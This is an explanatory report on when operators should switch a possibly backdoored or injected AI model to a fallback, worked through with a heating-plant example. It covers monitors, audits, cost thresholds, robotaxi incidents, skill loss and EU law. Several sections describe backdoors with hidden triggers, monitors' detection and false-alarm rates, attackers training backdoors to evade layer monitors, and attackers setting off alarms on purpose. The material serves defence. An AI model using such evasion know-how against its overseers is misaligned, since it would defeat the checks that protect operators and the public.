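Some actions can be undone by a second action, such as a refund for a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that records these compensating actions and runs them during a rollback, but notes that this works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. A refund may succeed if the money went to a supplier by mistake, but not if it went to an attacker. No action can undo an outsider's reading of confidential data or a family's night without heating.

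It is therefore safer to delay an action than to rely on undoing it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work that reduced irreversible mistakes by holding external actions in a buffer until software had checked them. The heating plant could hold every payment to a new account for a day, giving staff time to notice and cancel a fraudulent one. It can't wait a day to change a boiler setting in January, so the boilers need limits that apply as soon as a command arrives.

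## When should a system switch to its fallback if the model looks healthy?

Even with fixed limits on commands, the heating plant's operators have to decide when to switch to the fallback they have ready. This is difficult when the model answers on time and in the right format and nobody has found anything wrong. A Simplex decision module can trigger the switch based on a machine's physical state, without judging the AI. But if the model rates boilers for inspection or orders fuel, the operators have to weigh uncertain evidence about the model itself.

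### Available but wrong

Ordinary monitoring checks whether a service responds and how quickly, and a subverted model passes both checks. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that resilience rules miss the same problem. UK financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption the firm may allow, for each important service. If a firm defines this tolerance only as a length of outage, a service that degrades unnoticed while still running never breaches it.

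Shelby describes a failure with no attacker, in which a lender starts serving a new group of customers and its credit model, trained on the old group, makes steadily worse decisions. The model still scores every application on time, so every availability measure looks normal. Engineers call it a "grey failure" when a component is neither fully working nor fully failed, and Shelby considers this the normal way for AI to fail.

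The proposed remedy is to set a tolerance for wrong outputs as well as for outages. The firm decides in advance how wrong the outputs may become before it treats the service as failed and switches to the fallback. For the heating plant, the firm might allow six hours without heat, but only one hour with water more than 3 °C cooler than the weather requires.

A limit on the average error rate is poor protection against an attacker, who can cause a few serious errors instead of many small ones. If a plant accepts 2 percent of its boiler ratings being wrong, a model that always rates the one cracked boiler as sound could stay within that limit. The plant also needs a rule that rating a cracked boiler as sound even once counts as a failure.

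### What a targeted backdoor leaves unchanged

Suppose a backdoor makes the model rate every boiler serviced by one contractor as sound. The operators can check five kinds of evidence besides uptime.

| Signal | What the plant compares | Does this backdoor change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests | The model's ratings of old reports with the correct ratings | No, unless a test report names the contractor |
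| Independent checks of outputs | Some of today's ratings with those of a person or another model | Yes, but only for the contractor's boilers |
| Physical or accounting invariants | Quantities that must balance, such as fuel bought, burned and stored | No, because a false rating upsets no balance |
| Drift statistics | This month's mix of reports and ratings with earlier months | Hardly, if the contractor services few boilers |
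| Later outcomes | Old ratings with what inspections and breakdowns reveal | Yes, but perhaps only after a boiler fails |

Known-answer tests are easy to run, but they detect gradual decline much better than sabotage. Even if the model correctly answers a thousand test reports that lack the trigger, this is little evidence of how it will handle reports on the contractor's boilers.

One experiment with such tests did succeed. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) combined known-answer questions with a measure of how far the meaning of the model's answers had drifted from normal. It reports 92.5 percent accuracy and no false alarms on a model with a planted backdoor. On the known-answer questions, the model's answers had an average similarity to the stored answers of 0.98 in normal operation and 0.89 with the backdoor active, and the alarm threshold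 was 0.94. If the scores follow a bell curve with the reported spread, about one in five answers given with the backdoor active would still pass this part of the test. The test also worked only because the trigger affected the answers to the known-answer questions, which a backdoor confined to one contractor's boilers would not change.

Drift statistics are slow to reveal small changes. If the model rates 200 reports a day and normally marks about 40 as urgent, chance moves that figure by about 6 in either direction. If a backdoor suppressed one urgent rating a day, it would take about 290 days of records for the change to stand out by three standard deviations.

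Random audits are faster. If staff re-rate 10 of the 200 reports every day, they have a 5 percent chance each day of picking the corrupted one, and about an even chance of finding it within two weeks. A second model could re-rate all 200, although an instruction hidden in a report might fool both models.

Invariants are useful where the model handles quantities. If the plant starts the month with 500 tonnes of fuel, pays for 200 and burns 180, it should have 520 left. If the store holds only 490, 30 tonnes are unaccounted for, however convincing the model's summary is. The figures have to come from scales and meters that the model can't alter. An attacker who inflates the price per tonne would leave this balance intact, so the plant needs another check for prices.

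Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is much harder when a vendor runs the model, because the operator can't see inside it. The vendor may also change the version without notice, so a legitimate update can look like tampering. The plant can still test the model on questions with known answers, audit its outputs and weigh the plant's fuel, since none of these checks requires the model's files.

### Why ten false switches can be worth one true one

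Suppose the plant combines these signals into a monitor that catches 95 percent of compromised days, on which an attacker is actually steering the model. It also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of clean days, and one day in 1,000 is compromised. Over 100,000 days:

- 100 days are compromised, and the monitor raises an alarm on 95 of them.
- 99,900 days are clean, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 999 of them.

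Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9 percent. An operator might conclude that the monitor is useless, but the decision also depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model is subverted, C the cost of a day in fallback, and L the loss from a day with a subverted model. If the fallback prevents that loss, switching is worthwhile when

pL > C, or p > C/L

If a day with a subverted model is 100 times as harmful as a day in fallback, the operator should switch when the probability of subversion exceeds 1 percent. An alarm raises that probability from 0.1 to 8.7 percent, so the operator should switch, even though there will be about ten false switches for each true one. On a day without an alarm, the probability is about 0.005 percent, so the operator should stay with the model.

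The average costs over 1,000 days, counting a day in fallback as 1, are:

| Policy | Cost of fallback | Loss from the subverted model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always use the fallback | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Switch for a day after each alarm | 10.9 | 5 | 15.9 |

The third policy puts the plant in fallback about four days a year, nearly always unnecessarily. Running in fallback must do little enough harm to make that acceptable. The fallback also has to work, which is a separate problem. With these error rates, switching to fallback on a single alarm is not worthwhile if a day with a subverted model does less harm than about 11.5 days in fallback.

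It also stops being worthwhile if fewer than about one day in 9,400 is compromised, and the true rate is the number operators know least about. The closest measurements are of injections in documents. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden injections in about 1 percent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found injections on thousands of web pages, and most of the injections were built from a small set of templates.

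If 1 percent of the plant's days were compromised, 49 percent of the alarms would be real. But a résumé with an injection does not count as a compromised day. More than 90 percent of the injections that Zhang and colleagues found only added hidden material, such as lists of skills, and gave the model no instructions.

### What live monitors achieve

Limiting false alarms to 1 percent of clean days is a stricter standard than it appears, because most monitors judge documents or prompts one at a time. If an agent reads 200 documents a day and its monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of them, 87 percent of clean days will have at least one false alarm. To meet the 1 percent limit, the monitor could flag only about one harmless document in 20,000.

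In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors that screen what an agent's tools return. Some flagged no harmless outputs, and one flagged more than 90 percent of them. PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30 percent of the harmless outputs in the office simulation AgentDojo. This would have stopped 69 percent of the tasks, because one false alarm is enough to block a task.

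Liu then adjusted each detector to flag 1 percent of harmless outputs. PIGuard caught 95 percent of the injections in a benchmark similar to its training data but only 2 percent of those in AgentDojo. ProtectAI v2 caught 0.5 percent in AgentDojo, so an output it flagged there was less likely than average to contain an injection. The best detector, Horizon-Labs, which had learned from inputs similar to those an agent reads, caught 82 percent in AgentDojo and all of the injections in a second agent benchmark. False-alarm rates were fairly consistent across the two agent benchmarks, but a detector's rank at catching attacks on one was a poor guide to its rank on the other. An operator should therefore measure both false-alarm and detection rates on the plant's own documents.

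Other monitors read a model's internal activity. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes, simple classifiers trained on that activity, in six open models. Probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 80 percent of conversations from which the researchers had removed the injection. They had partly learned when attacks tend to occur in a conversation. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data and changing the classifier reduced this to 17 percent.

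With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1 percent of normal tool outputs, the retrained probes caught a median of 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent. They caught 82 percent in applications that were not in their training data.

Min, Pham and Sun built a monitor that can switch to a fallback before the model writes its first word (*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026). The monitor measures how the model's internal state changes across the series of layers that process the text, and compares the pattern with 200 clean examples. If the pattern is unusual enough, the software returns a safe standard message instead of the model's answer.

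In tests on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the monitor let through an average of 0.7 to 4.2 percent of prompts containing a backdoor trigger and blocked 12 to 16 percent of clean prompts. The averages exclude two of the 56 backdoored models, which misbehaved even without the trigger. On those two, the monitor let through about 77 percent of triggered prompts. The monitor learns what is normal from the suspect model itself, so if the model misbehaves all the time, there is little deviation to detect.

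The same calculation as for the plant's alarms shows what these error rates would mean if one input in 1,000 were an attack:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo (Liu) | 82% | 1% | 7.6% |
| PIGuard on AgentDojo (Liu) | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Retrained probe, familiar applications (Kale and Vishwanath) | 95% | about 1% | 8.7% |
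| Layer monitor on Qwen2.5-7B (Min and colleagues) | 99% | 15% | 0.6% |

The layer monitor catches the most attacks, but its alarms would not reach the 1 percent threshold for switching. False alarms matter more than missed attacks here because harmless inputs are much more common than attacks.

All these detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to evade the monitor, so Liu calls the measured ones upper bounds. Min and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the backdoor to keep the model's internal activity looking normal. With the strongest such training, the share of triggered prompts that got past the monitor rose from zero to 76.5 percent for one type of backdoor, and to 16.5 and 4 percent for two others. If an attacker cut the plant monitor's detection rate from 95 to 25 percent, an alarm would still justify switching, but the total cost would rise from 16 to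 85, not much better than having no monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Alarms as a weapon

An attacker who can't subvert the model may still be able to set off its monitor. In tests by Kale and Vishwanath, the standard probes flagged a median of 98 percent of harmless notices formatted like an injection. Anyone who can send the plant a document could therefore cause an alarm without a working attack. Retraining reduced the figure to 11 percent, and with the stricter threshold it was 2 percent. Maintenance manuals might also set off alarms, because they consist largely of instructions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its combined defences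 wrongly flagged 5.7 percent of legitimate material, mostly text that resembled instructions, such as documentation of system commands.

If an attacker can force the plant into fallback on more than about 95 days in 1,000, the plant would be better off without a monitor. The attacker may also want staff to get so tired of alarms that they ignore them, or may have found a weakness in the fallback.

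The plant can limit this by matching its response to the signal. If a detector flags a document, the software can set that document aside for a person to read while the model continues with the rest. The attacker then delays one report instead of disabling the whole service. The plant would save a full switch for signals that an outsider can't produce by sending text, such as a fuel balance that doesn't add up. Setting documents aside is still risky if the attacker can tamper with an honest contractor's reports, because the plant may then overlook an urgent repair.

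Kale and Vishwanath describe another arrangement in which the fast monitor only decides which outputs go to a slower second check. If 1 percent of outputs are attacks, the standard probes at their default setting would send 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each. The retrained probes would send 74,000.

A second check reduces false switches but also dismisses some real alarms. Suppose the plant's second check confirms 90 percent of real alarms and 10 percent of false ones, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. The plant would have little more than one false switch for each true one. But it would miss 14.5 percent of compromised days instead of 5 percent, and its total cost would be 16.4 instead of 15.9. The second check would lower the total cost only if fallback cost more than it does in this example.

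### Evidence for switching back

The plant can avoid that trade-off by switching at the first alarm and running the second check while the fallback runs the plant. It might then lose an hour to a false alarm instead of a day. The operators still need a standard for returning control, and the same 1 percent threshold applies.

The alarm has raised the probability of subversion to 8.7 percent. If the second check finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1.05 percent, still slightly too high for the plant to return control to the model. If the check missed only 5 percent of subverted models, the probability would fall to about 0.5 percent, and the plant could switch back.

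A quiet week after an alarm is weak evidence that the model is safe. The trigger may not have appeared, or the attacker may be waiting for the model to regain control. Running the same monitor again is not much better, because whatever misled it the first time is probably still there. The operators should look for the cause of the alarm, for example by having people or an unrelated model redo the work from that day, since those inputs are the most likely to contain a trigger. If they find a harmless cause, such as a supplier's new form, they can return control with some confidence. If they find no cause, reloading the same model file is no reason to trust the model, since the file may contain the backdoor.

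The plant could also run the model on live reports without acting on its answers, and compare those answers with the fallback's. A trigger that arrived during this trial would cause a visible error but no harm. The trial would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger did not appear during it.

### Alarms, scheduled checks and permanent limits

Alarms are meant to catch an attack as it happens, whereas a scheduled check runs even when the model shows no symptoms. A false alarm from a scheduled check also usually does less harm. For instance, the plant can inspect every update to the model's weights before installing it, so a false alarm delays the update while the old version keeps working. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model given a one-page summary of each update's changes flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. But it flagged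 only one of the 47 when its brief described the malicious change as intended, so the supplier of the update must not write the brief. Detectors of this kind also need recalibration. The one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged two of six clean models after a change in the training settings, until the researchers rescaled its scores.

Permanent limits need neither an alarm nor a schedule. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared one such limit, keeping the résumé's text in a separate channel from the instructions, with filtering on a synthetic set of résumés containing hidden instructions. Separation stopped every attack, while the full set of filters without it let 16.7 percent succeed. The choice of attacks favoured separation, because some were paraphrased to get past the filter but apparently none were designed to defeat the separation. Separation may also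 do little about the hidden lists of skills that make up most real injections, since those contain no instructions.

Limits on the model also raise the threshold for switching. Suppose the plant has its crew inspect every boiler monthly whatever the model says, requires approval for payments to new accounts, and keeps the water temperature within 3 °C of the value from the weather formula. If these rules reduce the loss from a compromised day from the equivalent of 100 days on fallback to 10, the threshold rises from a 1 percent chance of compromise to 10 percent, and a single alarm no longer justifies switching. The average loss over 1,000 days would be equivalent to 10 days on fallback without any switching and 11.4 with a switch at every alarm. Limits alone would therefore result in a smaller loss than the 15.9 for alarms alone, provided that they don't hamper the model's ordinary work.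 The plant could then investigate after a single alarm and switch only if a second, independent signal supported it.

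## What still works when the AI is switched off?

Switching away from a suspect model helps only if something else can do its work. At the heating plant, a formula can set the water temperature from the weather, and the homes will stay warm. But if the people who used to read the maintenance reports left two years ago, nobody can take over ranking the boilers. The plant's emergency plan might use the same phrase, "revert to manual operation", for both tasks.

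### Three degrees of dependence

Shelby proposes that firms sort their AI dependencies in advance, along two axes. Criticality is how badly an important service would suffer if the AI component failed. Substitutability is how easily the firm could keep the service going without that component, and it has three classes:

- Substitutable: the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
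- Degradable: the service could continue on a reduced or non-AI path, such as a manual process or a set of fixed rules, without exceeding the disruption the firm has decided it can tolerate.
- Irreducible: no workable fallback exists, so the service fails with the AI.

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit, and try to make the component replaceable |
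| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch that critical services don't come to depend on it |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring and change control |

Shelby illustrates the classes with invented but typical examples from British finance. In one, a language model answers customers' first questions. The firm's contact centre still has enough staff to take over, so the dependency is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. But the firm may cut staff who seem idle. Suppose customers ask 5,000 questions a day and the centre has 100 people who can each answer 50. The model takes over 70 percent of the questions, and the firm reduces the centre to 40 people, who can easily answer the remaining 1,500. If the firm then has to switch the model off, those 40 people can answer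 only 2,000 questions a day, leaving 3,000 unanswered. The staff cuts have moved the dependency towards Tier 1, even though the software hasn't changed.

In another example, a firm replaces the fixed rules that flagged suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. If it has scrapped the old rules and has no other way to screen payments, the dependency is irreducible. An attacker who subverts the model could get chosen payments through, and if the firm discovered this, it would have to let every payment pass unchecked or stop them all. Shelby suggests keeping a set of fallback rules and updating them, because criminals change their methods and rules that nobody has updated for three years will miss the newer ones.

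Shelby's classes describe what happens when a component is lost or gets worse. When a component is subverted, the attack may also affect its fallback. A replacement model may share the old one's weakness. Contact-centre staff who take over from a subverted assistant may open customer records that it has been editing for months. The operator therefore has to know what each fallback relies on.

| Fallback | What must remain trustworthy | Must someone detect trouble first? |
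|---|---|---|
| Another model | Its origin, and the records and tools it takes over | Yes |
| Fixed rules or a formula | The rules and the measurements they use | Yes, unless they run all the time as a limit on the AI |
| Manual operation | The instruments, records and controls that people use | Yes, unless the operator schedules it |
| Safe stop | The sensors, the brakes and the software that chooses how to stop | Someone or something must notice a dangerous condition, but not an attack |

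### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby mainly argues that writing a fallback into a plan achieves nothing unless the firm also pays for the people and equipment it needs. Human oversight counts as a fallback only if the firm has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. If the firm has dismantled the manual process or let it deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback fictional and treats the dependency as irreducible, regardless of what the firm has recorded in its register.

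A small survey suggests that firms rely on people to oversee AI agents but seldom rehearse AI incidents with them. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports on theCUBE Research's study of 25 technology and security leaders. Nineteen had AI agents in production, and none of those 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had tested an incident involving AI. Eleven admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what their agents had done across different systems, which staff would need to know when they took over. The sample is too small to describe a whole industry, but the results are still worrying because approving an agent's payments doesn't teach staff to make them without it.

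The heating plant could practise by running without the model on a fixed day. This would also stop a hidden attacker from acting through the model that day, even if nobody had detected the attack. The security benefit alone would not justify the time in fallback, though. Under the assumptions used earlier for the plant's monitor, a manual day every week would put the plant in fallback for about 143 days per 1,000 and avoid a loss equivalent to about 14 days in fallback. One manual day a month would take 33 days and avoid a loss equivalent to about 3. The plant would have to justify manual days by what the crew learns, such as which password has expired and which valve no longer turns.

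### The safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

A machine's simplest fallback is to stop. Two incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco, neither of them an attack, show how much a safe stop can depend on.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

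Cruise (2024) commissioned an investigation report and later filed it with California's utilities regulator. In it, the engineering consultancy Exponent traces the car's second movement to the software wrongly inferring a side impact. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. Just before the collision, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, and the software placed her at the car's side. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

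A much cruder check stopped the car. One rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others, and about 5.8 seconds after the impact the software treated this as a malfunction and began stopping the car. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. The wheel check had no information about a pedestrian, but it didn't depend on the software that had lost track of her.

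On paper, Cruise had a good five-level scheme for graceful degradation. With the mildest fault, the car could finish its shift. At the second level, it completed its trip and returned to base, and at the third it pulled over. The fourth handed control to a secondary system that slowed the car while steering it out of places such as intersections. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane. A scheme like this works only if the car correctly detects what it has lost. Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the crash, so the fallback worked as designed but relied on wrong information about the street.

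The car industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car shouldn't move again until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, and has waited briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman speculates that public criticism of Cruise cars that had stopped and blocked traffic may have pushed the designers towards clearing the road quickly.

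Koopman worked from the published reports, which are partly redacted, and recommends assuming that they portray Cruise as favorably as possible. Even so, Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The pull-over used the same object tracking and map as normal driving, so an attacker who corrupted either one might influence what the car did after a collision as well as before it. A safer design would use separate, simple signals to choose how to stop, as the rover in Pisa did with its laser distances, and would keep the car where it is when those signals conflict.

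### Hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

Staying put causes its own problems when many machines do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may cross and waits for the answer.

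That procedure had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. According to Waymo's filing to the California regulator (2026), some lights had failed by noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

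Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it by hand. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing counts stops, and one car could make several. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

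The consequences for the city were more serious than one would expect from the retrieval rate. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals and at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Robotaxis blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that such gridlock is hard to clear if remote staff handle each car separately, because one car may have to move before another can.

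A queue of this kind forms abruptly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait nearly 14 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers.

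Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo manager told the March 2026 hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent another such backlog. But the message that marks a region also removes a human check from every car in it, so an attacker who could fake that message would have a new way to influence the fleet.

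The same arithmetic applies to any organisation that uses one model in many places. If a company runs 40 heating plants with the same model and finds evidence of a backdoor, it has to switch all 40 to fallback on the same day. Six engineers who can each run two plants by hand may have been enough for every earlier fault, because those faults came one at a time. Now they could cover only 12 plants, and the other 28 would need a fallback that runs without an engineer.

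### Do people keep the skill?

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres when they worked without the AI. They compared how often the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and the three months after.

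*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in unassisted examinations, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4 percent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after statistical adjustment for other factors. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the decline appeared in several centres and in most of the doctors.

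The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The computer scientist Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, and that heavier workloads might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that the season or a longer trend may have contributed. The choice of which patients to examine with the AI could also have lowered the rate. About half of the later examinations used it, and if doctors preferred to use it on patients more likely to have adenomas, the unassisted group would show a lower detection rate even if the doctors had lost no skill.

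A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

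| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with the AI, but their results without it were about the same at the end as at the beginning, after adjusting for patient differences. This is reassuring, though the trial was small. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is still consistent with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Also, one study counted polyps and the other only adenomas.

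This evidence doesn't settle whether a few months of AI assistance makes a doctor worse at colonoscopy. Either way, colonoscopy is a favourable example for an operator planning a fallback, because the doctor still holds the instrument and looks at the screen, and so uses most of the skill every day. A boiler operator whose model chooses every setting gets no practice at choosing them. That is closer to the situation at Norsk Hydro, where nobody in the workforce had ever run some of the machines by hand.

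People also often have to take over from an AI during a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that stress, too much information and cognitive bias degrade people's decisions at such times, and they call for substantial investment in simulation training and exercises. They still want people in charge of unexpected events, because an AI may fail when events go beyond what its designers modelled.

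People who have kept their skill also need information. A doctor may know how to treat a patient but still struggle if the only convenient way to get records or test results was through an AI model that summarised them or passed them on. At the heating plant, a crew that knows how to run the boilers will still struggle if the model was also where everyone looked up which valve had been faulty since October. A weekly printed list of known faults, made from records that the model can't edit, would be a cheap part of the fallback.

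### How long does it take to replace a model?

Shelby's first class, substitutable, depends on a replacement arriving in "acceptable" time, but Shelby gives no figures for how long that is or how long real replacements have taken. Shelby's planned future work includes a score that measures the effort and time needed.

In February 2026, President Trump told US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and gave some of them, including the Department of Defense, six months to phase the models out. The deadline shows how much time officials thought a large organisation might need, but not how long any agency took or whether its work suffered in the meantime.

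Connecting a new model can be the quick part. Shelby recommends an abstraction layer, software that sits between the firm's applications and the model so the firm can change providers without rewriting the applications. Firms should also avoid features that only one provider offers. With such a layer, the heating plant might switch its maintenance reports to a different model within an afternoon.

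Finding out whether the new model is good enough takes longer. To be 95 percent confident that the model misses fewer than one serious fault in 100, the plant needs to test it on about 300 reports of serious faults, even if it misses none. This is because a model that missed exactly 1 percent would still catch all 300 about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If only two of the plant's 200 daily reports describe a serious fault, collecting 300 takes 150 days. A plant that has kept its old reports, along with what the inspectors eventually found, could run the test overnight.

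The plant can do most of this in advance. It could choose a standby model of different origin, test it on the archive, and repeat the test whenever either supplier changes its model. The test would measure ordinary competence and would probably miss a backdoor. It would also have to cover the instructions and tools the plant tuned for its current model, since a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another.

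The fallback has to last until the replacement is ready, so how long people can sustain it matters as much as whether it works on the first day. If the crew can read all the reports for three weeks by working overtime, but the replacement takes eight weeks, the plant has no working fallback for five weeks. It could shorten that gap by reducing the work, for example by having the crew read only the reports on the oldest boilers and inspect the other boilers on a fixed schedule.

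### Functions with no manual past

AI improved some functions that people already performed. A doctor can do a colonoscopy without a computer marking the screen, and a contact centre can answer questions if it has the staff. The older process may have deteriorated, but people could in principle restore it.

Other functions exist only because of the AI, so there is no manual operation to revert to. No crew ever adjusted the valves in 5,000 homes every ten minutes to match the weather. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing the load on an electricity grid within milliseconds, which people are too slow to do. They would allow full automation there only within predefined safety constraints and with fallback mechanisms. At that speed, a fallback has to be automatic too.

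Sometimes the operator can do without the AI's function, provided that the underlying service continues. If the heating company switches off the model that adjusts the valves, each valve can go to a fixed setting. The homes will be less evenly heated and the company will burn more fuel, but nobody will freeze. The designers have to build that setting into the valves beforehand and keep the model from changing it.

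A driverless taxi is a harder case because, without a driver in the car, the service has no manual version to return to. Koopman thinks that Cruise probably removed its drivers too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. The city could manage without robotaxis for an evening, but not if they blocked fire engines, so in a blackout the critical function of these cars was to get out of the way. For that, the company needed people who could reach the cars and move them, and a hotline that somebody answered.

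An AI can also become indispensable by letting the operator run with less spare capacity. Suppose that demand for heat on the coldest day peaks at 100 megawatts, and the plant has boilers for 110. The model learns to warm some buildings a few hours early, which lowers the peak to 85. The company then sells a 20-megawatt boiler that it no longer seems to need, leaving 90. If it has to switch the model off in January, peak demand returns to 100 megawatts and the plant is 10 short. Some homes will be cold even if the crew is well trained and the valves go to their fixed settings as planned. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the boiler, rent a mobile one each winter, or agree in advance with large customers, such as a swimming pool, that their heat will be cut first.

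## What must operators be able to show, and how can it be tested?

A heating company that sells its spare boiler saves money every year until it has to switch the model off. It would be less likely to sell the boiler if a regulator required proof that homes would stay warm without the model. Several laws now require something close to that, though they differ on whether a model that keeps giving answers, but wrong ones, counts as a failure.

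### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the requirements for these systems' accuracy, robustness and security. Providers may make a system robust through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A provider can therefore comply without any fallback.

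That sentence comes from a paragraph about errors and faults. The next paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter "their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. This covers a model that stays available while an attacker steers it. But Article 15 does not require the system's function to continue during the attack, or set a figure for how much correct output the system must still produce.

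These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include heating supply. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, the starting date is 2 August 2028.

Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement, but no such standard exists yet for robustness or security.

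The law that postponed these dates, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not count.

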